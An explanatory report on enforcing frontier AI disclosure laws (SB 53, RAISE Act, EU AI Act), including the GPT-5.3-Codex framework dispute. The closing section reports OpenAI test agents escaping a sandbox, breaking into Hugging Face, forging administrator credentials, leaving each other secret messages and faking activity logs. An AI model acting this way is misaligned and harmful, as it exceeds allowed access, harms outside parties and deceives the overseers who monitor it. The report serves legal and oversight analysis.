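# Enforcing frontier AI disclosure laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU rules for general-purpose AI

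## What the disclosure laws require and who enforces them

Frontier AI disclosure laws require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage the risk of catastrophe, report serious incidents to a public authority, and be truthful about both. California enacted the first such law in the United States, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act places comparable duties on providers of general-purpose AI models and gives the European Commission stronger powers than either state has.

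These laws require AI developers to give information to the public or a regulator, but not to get permission before training or releasing a model. By contrast, a drug maker in the United States cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. A licensing authority like the FDA has the most power before a product is released, because it can refuse approval. An authority enforcing a disclosure law mostly acts later, after somebody notices that a document is missing, late or false.

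Legislatures choose disclosure, the weaker instrument, largely because they know so little about frontier AI. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, warns that lawmakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. According to the report, SB 53 eases this dilemma by getting evidence from the companies that lawmakers can use to write later rules. John Bailey takes a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the state laws. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

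### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a frontier-AI bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that was tougher than SB 53, and convened a group of experts. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which the group published in June 2025, recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify". SB 53, also by Wiener, adopted key elements of the report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025.

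A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor", SB 1047, and its approach "very light-touch". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the requirements that were dropped. SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a full shutdown capability in place before training began, to undergo an independent audit every year, and to report incidents within 72 hours. New York has since adopted the 72-hour deadline. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes Illinois's SB 315 as nearly identical to the California and New York laws, but SB 315 adds mandatory independent audits.

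### What SB 53 requires

Who must comply with California's SB 53 depends on training compute and revenue. The statute, archived by AGORA as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting the original run and any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. A *large frontier developer* is one whose combined revenue with its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

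Most of the act's duties fall on large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report with each model, report incidents and refrain from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but civil penalties apply only to the large ones.

The central concept is *catastrophic risk*: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; conduct by the model, without meaningful human oversight, that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Information that people can already find elsewhere in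 much the same form does not count, and a fall in a company's share price is not property damage. The definition does not cover bias, defamation or copyright, which take up a good part of the public argument over AI.

A large frontier developer has to write and publish a *safety framework* (the statute's term is "frontier AI framework"), its own document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The act lists ten topics for it. Among them are:

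- the thresholds by which the developer judges that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the mitigations it then applies;
- its use of outside assessors;
- the protection of unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts;
- the risk from models that the company uses internally, including models that get round its oversight.

Each developer chooses its own thresholds, and the act does not specify how cautious they must be. The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

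A developer must also publish a *transparency report* by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. For a smaller developer, the report contains little more than the release date, languages, intended uses, any restrictions and contact details. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. It may include all this in a system card, the technical document that laboratories commonly publish with a new model. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years, which preserves the evidence for any dispute.

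SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a model, so a model used only within the company does not need one. But large frontier developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's public records law.

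OES also receives the incident reports. A frontier developer of any size has 15 days from discovery to report a *critical safety incident*. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, where death or bodily injury results;
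- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model, where death or bodily injury results;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has come to harm.

The duty of truthfulness is the broadest because it isn't tied to a particular document. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead about whether they follow their own frameworks. As the act is worded, a statement in a blog post or an interview could breach this rule, just as one in a system card could. The rule exempts statements that a developer makes in good faith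 and that are reasonable in the circumstances.

Only the California attorney general can seek a penalty for breaches of these duties, and only by suing. Senator Scott Wiener's September 2025 press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, says that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. OES reviews the incident reports but cannot fine anyone. The act contains no clause that lets OES or the attorney general inspect a model or demand the tests behind a summary, although Singer and colleagues describe its approach as empowering government to verify what companies claim. The act leaves part of this checking to *covered employees*, the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, whom it protects when they report violations.

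Fixed thresholds quickly become outdated in this field. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Only the legislature can change them.

### The RAISE Act as amended

New York's original bill went well beyond disclosure. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", in the Future of Privacy Forum's summary. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, but negotiated a further act to amend it, which she signed on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley Rein.

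The amendment replaced the original article with one that follows SB 53, often word for word, and dropped the prohibition. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same thresholds as California's law, 10^26 operations and $500 million, and the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. As in California, large frontier developers must provide a safety framework, transparency reports and summaries of internal-use risk, and they are subject to the same rule against false statements.

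New York's law differs only slightly from California's on paper, though most of the differences favor the regulator. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Its framework must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), New York's banking and insurance regulator. The office must agree to any departure from the quarterly schedule for risk summaries, whereas California lets the developer choose a different schedule. It can also write regulations, and may consider further reporting or publication requirements. California's OES has no comparable power to add to the duties in SB 53.

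The New York attorney general brings the lawsuits, and the act rules out private ones. It has no whistleblower section.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act is a much broader statute, and only one of its chapters concerns general-purpose models. *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, from PubAffairs Bruxelles, reports that the Commission's guidelines classify a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language. Every provider of such a model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Heavier duties apply to models "with systemic risk". The *EU AI Act* ties this status to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and sets no revenue test for it.

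Systemic risk is also broader than catastrophic risk. The definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths. Providers of these models must evaluate them and notify the Commission that they exist. Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, secure the models against attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

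The Code of Practice of July 2025 spells out what those broad phrases mean. The Code is voluntary. Providers that sign it can rely on it to show compliance, and those that don't must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. Signatories write a Safety and Security Framework, the European counterpart of California's safety framework, and the Code is more specific about its contents. On governance, SB 53 requires a developer only to describe its internal practices. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code's framework must set out who holds each of four responsibilities: oversight of systemic risk, ownership of it, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must also give those people adequate staff, money, information and computing power.

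The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. In between, the AI Office received information from providers and held what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" (*The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The AI Office still prefers these talks to its other tools. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code.

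According to Wiener's press release, European companies give their safety plans privately to an agency, while SB 53's disclosures are "more high level" but public. Journalists and outside researchers can therefore catch a breach by comparing a company's Californian framework with what it does. In Europe that work falls mainly to the AI Office, which sees more detail.

| Regime | Who must comply | What they disclose | Who receives it | Who enforces | When it applies |
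|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); most duties only for large ones (revenue over $500 million) | Safety framework; transparency reports; summaries of internal-use risk; critical safety incidents within 15 days | The public (framework, transparency reports); OES (summaries, incidents) | California attorney general | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same documents; critical safety incidents within 72 hours; a statement of ownership and contacts | The public (framework, transparency reports); DFS office (the rest) | New York attorney general; DFS office for the ownership statement | January 1, 2027 |
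| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties above 10^25 operations | Training-content summary; technical documentation; for systemic-risk models, serious incidents and, under the Code, a Safety and Security Framework | The public (training-content summary); AI Office (most of the rest) | European Commission, through the AI Office | Duties August 2, 2025; enforcement powers August 2, 2026 |

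### Where "disclosure-only" is inexact

As shorthand for "no licence", the phrase "disclosure-only" fits all three regimes. Taken literally, it is wrong about each of them.

Both state laws require a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its safety framework. A company that publishes an honest framework and then ignores it has broken the law. Both penalty clauses list failure to follow the framework as a separate violation, though the state does not choose the commitments in the framework.

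New York's registration requirement comes closest to a licence in form. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with the DFS office and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact persons. The office may ask for more information, but if a developer files and pays, the act gives the office no power to turn it away because its model looks dangerous.

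The EU rules go furthest beyond disclosure. A provider of a systemic-risk model must reduce the risk as well as describe it. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, although providers don't need approval before putting a model on the market. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives a state authority a comparable power to take a model off the market.

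## How a developer's own safety framework becomes binding

California cannot order a model off the market, but it can make a large developer pay for breaking SB 53. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces the penalty clause. A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish or transmit a compliant version of a document that the act requires;
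- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its own framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident as the act requires;
- fails to comply with its own safety framework.

The amount depends on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million for each one.

A developer can be penalized for a framework that omits one of the act's ten topics, just as it can for having no framework, because a document has to be "compliant". The yearly review of the framework and the duty to keep unredacted documents have no penalty of their own, since the penalty clause does not mention them. A missed review is clearly punishable only if the developer promised one in its framework, because it has then broken that framework.

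The clause does not cover smaller frontier developers. A frontier developer that took in $400 million last year, for example, would break the act by lying about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 has no fine for it. The legislature knew it was leaving this gap. In its findings, in AGORA's copy of the act, it wrote of sparing "smaller companies behind the frontier" and accepted that such companies may need further legislation later. But revenue is a poor measure of whether a company is behind the frontier. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell could train one of the strongest models in the world and still fall below the revenue threshold.

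### What "comply with" adds

The most unusual part of the clause is that a company can be fined for breaking a framework it wrote itself. Large developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before 2026. A developer that departed from its framework faced criticism, but no law specific to frontier AI required it to comply. Compliance is now a statutory duty, so a court can examine whether the company followed its framework.

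OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes procedures that can become legal duties. Before release, every covered model goes through automated tests. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report, which an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews. If a framework like this is the company's framework under SB 53, skipping the report is a violation. The attorney general would not have to show that the model was dangerous or that anybody was hurt.

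Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is more critical of SB 53. It measures the act against principles that call for verified compliance and concludes that it "merely provides disclosure of intent". That seems too harsh, since a large developer must also do what it says it will do. The criticism is more accurate about verification, because SB 53 provides for no routine check that the developer has done so.

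### What limits the proof

Procedural promises are the easiest to enforce. Promises about how safe a model must be are much harder to enforce because frameworks tend to leave that to the company's judgment. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group, appointed by OpenAI's leadership, assesses whether they do, and leadership can reject its advice. Because the framework openly allows this, overruling the group does not in itself breach the framework.

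A framework can allow a developer to lower its own standards. OpenAI's lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and publicly announce the change, and it must stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause when it appeared in April 2025. Under SB 53, a company that used such a clause as written would be complying with its framework.

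The company can also change the text at any time without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes and justifies a material change within 30 days. The act doesn't define an adequate justification, and the company may commit to less in the new version than it did in the old one. The act also doesn't require publication before the change takes effect, so a company could loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule and tell the public weeks later. But a later edit probably can't undo a violation of the rule in force on the day of release, because nothing in the act allows that.

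Redactions remove some of the evidence that outsiders would need, and summaries can omit more, because the transparency report only has to summarize risk assessments. Details left out of a summary are not redactions, so the company need not flag them, and the five-year retention rule does not clearly cover them.

The act makes an exception for statements made in good faith, but only if they were also reasonable. The exception covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework and therefore fails to follow it cannot use this defense, although a court might consider its honesty when judging how severe the violation was.

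### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches that level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the rating as a precaution. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity evaluations. In one, which simulates attacks on a computer network, it solved 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but could not rule it out. CEO Sam Altman was blunter on X, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

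The Preparedness Framework has a table listing the "risk-specific safeguard guidelines" that follow from a High rating. For High cybersecurity, the guidelines include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", described in Appendix C.2, "for large-scale internal deployment".

Safeguards against misalignment address harm that a model causes on its own, rather than harm from a user's misuse. According to the framework's risk column, models that combine long-range autonomy with the ability to get past OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack.

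The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its commitments. It alleged that GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed the High threshold for cyber capability, but that OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place before deployment (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". It relied on a note in the system card, where it had called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that the safeguards were needed only when High cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that autonomy.

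Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded to OpenAI's claim of ambiguity by writing, "It doesn't look ambiguous to me." He thought the company should have admitted that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

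#### Which reading fits the text?

The wording favors the critics. The line on misalignment has a condition, "for large-scale internal deployment", and the line on misuse just above it has another, "for external deployment". If OpenAI wanted long-range autonomy to be a condition too, it could have said so in the line on misalignment.

Appendix C.2, which the disputed line cites, is a bigger problem for OpenAI. It lists five claims the company can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI would support with evaluations of long-range autonomy. The appendix therefore treats a lack of autonomy as a way to meet the requirement, whereas OpenAI reads it as a reason the requirement never applies, which would make this part of the appendix almost redundant.

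OpenAI's best argument comes from the layout of the table. If the safeguards are "risk-specific", each should address a risk in the neighboring column, and the only misalignment risk there depends on long-range autonomy. Another table in the framework is ambiguous. Under its row on long-range autonomy, a model with High capability in any tracked category requires a "misalignment" safeguards report. That requirement could apply to all High models or, as OpenAI would want, only to those that also have long-range autonomy.

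OpenAI's reading is therefore possible, but it requires applying a condition from one column to another. It is hard to predict whether a court would be generous enough to accept it, because courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against its drafter but tend to interpret penal provisions in the defendant's favor. A safety framework under SB 53 somewhat resembles both, and the act has no rule for resolving ambiguities.

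#### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

Even if a court accepted OpenAI's reading, the company's position would still depend on GPT-5.3-Codex lacking long-range autonomy. OpenAI admits in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that the model lacked it.

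Other evidence in the card is mixed. OpenAI writes that the model's results on the simulated networks suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security firm Irregular tested it on. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

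OpenAI also assumed that the model had High cybersecurity capability because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not measure that reliably. The framework doesn't clearly require the cautious assumption about autonomy, so this difference in treatment may not be a breach, but it makes the company's position less convincing.

OpenAI also could not easily say that it had met the requirement. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex asynchronously, so the monitoring could not stop harm as it happened. OpenAI concedes in the card that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. The company could have tried to rely on the model's good behavior instead, since it believed the monitoring indicated a low propensity for misalignment.

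#### What a lawsuit would have to show

Besides having the better reading of one line, the attorney general would need to show that GPT-5.3-Codex was trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold for models covered by SB 53, and that the internal deployment was "large-scale". The system card gives no figure for training operations, and the framework does not define "large-scale".

The state would also have to show that in February the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under SB 53. In Nolan's account, OpenAI disputed what the document meant but not whether it was binding. The duty to publish a framework began on January 1, so if neither the Preparedness Framework nor any other published document met that requirement, OpenAI would have violated the duty to publish.

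OpenAI owed nothing more if the note in the system card only explained what the framework had always meant, but if the note materially changed the rule, the company had 30 days, until March 7, to publish a modified framework with a justification.

The argument also matters for models released after GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.4 Thinking was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with mitigations for High cybersecurity capability, and OpenAI built the model's cyber safety approach on the one for GPT-5.3-Codex.

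By early December 2026 no court had publicly ruled on the disputed line. In a separate incident in July, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a formal investigation of that incident. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (LAist, 2026) also connects the suit to the Hugging Face hack.

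That incident shows that the danger behind the disputed line was real, since models with strong hacking skills got out of an internal test. OpenAI wrote afterwards, in a passage that KQED quotes, that it needed to strengthen its "monitoring during internal testing". However, the incident can't show what GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of in February.

### The incentive to promise less

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. His remark also points to a weakness in the law, since a company can be fined for breaking a demanding promise but not for leaving it out of its framework. The law firm ZwillGen advises large developers to bring their policies together in one framework and ensure "rigorous compliance"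 with it. Companies could make compliance easier by writing frameworks that are difficult to break.

OpenAI's later documents at least partly fit this worry. On May 28, 2026, the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to serve as its framework under SB 53. The document states that it is designed to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of frontier AI laws, and it also serves as the public summary of the company's framework under the EU Code of Practice. The older Preparedness Framework continues alongside it, and OpenAI (2026) said that it includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

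| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it addresses | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Safeguards for a model that can automate cyberattacks | A specific list, including the disputed line on misalignment | "Appropriate" mitigations that reduce risk to "acceptable levels" |
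| Internal use | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment at High cybersecurity capability | Covered "in some cases", for risks from models that circumvent oversight |
| Who handles changes to the text | The Safety Advisory Group reviews them and makes a recommendation | The legal department oversees them |

The new framework covers more kinds of harm than the old one, the Preparedness Framework. It adds tiers for loss of control, and its threshold for harm matches California's, whereas the old framework was written for much larger disasters. But its commitments are weaker. It defines the middle tier of cyber risk in almost the same words as the old High threshold, but includes no equivalent of the line that caused the dispute.

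If OpenAI now departs only from the Preparedness Framework, it has not obviously failed to comply with its statutory framework. The attorney general could still argue that OpenAI made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, but OpenAI could then invoke the good-faith exception, which would not apply to a charge of breaking the statutory framework.

OpenAI may have had reasons for writing the new document other than escaping the February dispute. A single text for California and the EU has practical advantages. Anthropic also published a document specifically for SB 53 before the law took effect and before anyone had accused a developer of breaking it (*Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, 2025). Separating legal commitments from voluntary ones may simply be careful legal practice. Whatever the motive, the promises outside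 the statutory framework are harder to enforce.

OpenAI's changes after July 2026 show the same separation. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring. In an account of its preparations for the Astra model, OpenAI wrote that the risk of a model taking unauthorized actions "applies to both internal development and external deployment". This position is close to the critics' reading of the disputed line.

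But these were changes in practice. In the following weeks, ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks edits to companies' policy pages, recorded a change to the statutory framework's web page on September 9 and classified it as formatting. OpenAI must be truthful when it describes its new practices in a blog post, but unless it writes them into the framework, it can drop them without publishing a justification.

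In August OpenAI called for SB 53 itself to go further, although it had lobbied against the bill the year before, according to Fortune (2026). An expert in the article suspected that stricter rules would also hold back OpenAI's competitors. Another, less cynical explanation is that a strict promise in a developer's own framework exposes only that developer to liability, while a rule in the statute would bind its rivals too.

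Defenders of the approach can answer that a published framework at least gives courts and critics a fixed text to cite. The February dispute supports this, because the Midas Project could point to a particular line and OpenAI had to defend a particular interpretation of it. The system card contained the note about ambiguous wording on the day of release, which suggests that somebody at OpenAI had compared the launch with the framework before any outsider complained. A company that weakens its framework must also publish the new version and a justification, so critics can compare the new version with the old one.

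Even a soft framework contains some promises that a court can test. OpenAI's new framework says the company must not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, must document why it considers the risk acceptable, and must reassess the framework at least once every 12 months. The attorney general could prove that a justification or reassessment was missing. It would be far harder to prove that OpenAI set the "acceptable" level too high, because SB 53 leaves that choice to the company.

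The state could also argue that a framework that barely describes the company's thresholds or mitigations is not a "compliant" document in the first place. The strength of this argument depends on how much detail a framework needs, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

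## Incident reports, risk summaries and audits

The attorney general can't sue over a breach that nobody outside the company knows about. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a framework, but it is much harder to find out what happens inside a laboratory before a model's release. SB 53 gives California two official sources of information about this: reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risk from internal use. Developers write both, and at least at first, they judge whether there is anything to report.

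### What reaches the Office of Emergency Services

OES collects these documents through a secure online portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. An incident report can be short. The act requires OES to ask for the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to attach logs or test results. If it later learns more, it may file an amended report but doesn't have to.

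The 24-hour alert for imminent danger to life is separate from the 15-day report and need not go to OES. A company that found its model had helped someone develop a biological weapon, for example, would have to alert the police or another suitable authority within a day and still report to OES within 15 days.

Members of the public can also report incidents. OES must review reports from developers, but it only "may" review reports from the public, including those from victims of an incident.

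Large frontier developers must send OES summaries of internal-use risk quarterly, or on another reasonable schedule that they give OES in writing. A bigger weakness than this flexibility is that the duty covers only "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to send. The developer's own safety framework largely determines when it makes one, and OpenAI's covers internal use only "in some cases".

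Incident reports and risk summaries are closed to the public because both are exempt from California's public records law. OES must also limit access to reports about the internal use of frontier models to staff with a specific need to know. It may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. But AGORA's copy of the act does not require OES to send them to the attorney general, the only official who can sue.

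There is good reason for some of this secrecy. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups warned in 2025 that criminals and foreign adversaries might try to obtain the summaries, and a description of how a model gets around its overseers could help an attacker. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company has reported anything.

From January 1, 2027, OES must produce an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report will contain only anonymized and aggregated information, so the public will not learn which models were involved, as LAist points out. Even a count of incidents would be useful, because a count of zero in a year when several companies admitted losing control of their models would give legislators good evidence that the definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow.

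### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could exploit software flaws when the models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to OpenAI's first disclosure (2026), the company had turned off some of the safeguards it applies to its public products to find the upper limit of the models' ability.

The models were supposed to work without internet access, but they got online, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents, which were the many copies of the models working on separate tasks, coordinated through an improvised message board. About 1,200 agents found the board and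 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes a count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13.

The agents obtained some private data and credentials from Hugging Face and used accounts on several other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data, and no published account mentions anyone being hurt.

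The dates matter because the reporting deadline runs from discovery.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity; on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and later resumes the tests |
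| July 9–13 | Agents reach the open internet and break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its models to the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| August 10 | OES tells a legislative hearing that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside researchers publish detailed reports |

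The June 27 alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Was it a critical safety incident?

At the August 10 hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The act has four categories of critical safety incident, and the hack clearly did not fit three of them.

**Access to model weights.** Nothing OpenAI has published shows that the agents stole or altered a frontier model's weights. Even if they had, the theft or alteration would count under the act only if it resulted in death or bodily injury.

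**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The agents' conduct closely fits the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which lists both a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and an escape from the developer's control. But the harm was far below the act's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. The act counts intangible property, so damage to data might qualify, but nothing in the published accounts suggests losses on that scale. A risk of a billion-dollar loss materializes only when the loss occurs, so it would be a stretch to argue that a catastrophic risk "materialized" when the agents got loose, regardless of the eventual damage.

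**Loss of control.** OpenAI lost control of its models in any ordinary sense, but the act also requires that the loss of control cause death or bodily injury, and this one caused neither.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, complained at the hearing that SB 53 leaves "gaping holes" in what the state can learn about cyberattacks. She described loss of control as requiring a foreseeable risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). This overstates the threshold for a loss-of-control report, because one injury is enough. But her complaint is fair, since a cyberattack can severely damage data and finances without injuring anyone.

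#### The deception category

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring. It does not require any harm, but the deception must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

Much of the public discussion left out this category or quickly dismissed it. The background paper for the August hearing describes reportable incidents only in terms of death, injury and damage. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the act "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

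The exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer in order to defeat its controls. A test that tempts a model to lie to its overseers would qualify, since a developer would learn little from such a test if it had to report every lie it elicited as an emergency. OpenAI's evaluation had a different purpose, which was to prompt models to exploit the software they were given. OpenAI describes what they did instead as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Some of the conduct also took place outside any evaluation, since an agent posted the first message on the improvised board during a training run on May 12.

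OpenAI could argue that a test which encourages hacking and removes safeguards is bound to elicit attempts to get around controls. That is a reasonable description of the test, but accepting the argument would extend an exclusion for tests of deception to nearly all tests of hacking.

Much of what the agents did was breaking in, which is not in itself deception. However, according to Mission Local, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a clear case of deceiving a monitor. OpenAI's timeline also records agents forging administrator credentials on its internal systems. The agents' ultimate aim was to pass a test, but the definition probably still covers their conduct, because they could have subverted OpenAI's controls as a means to that end.

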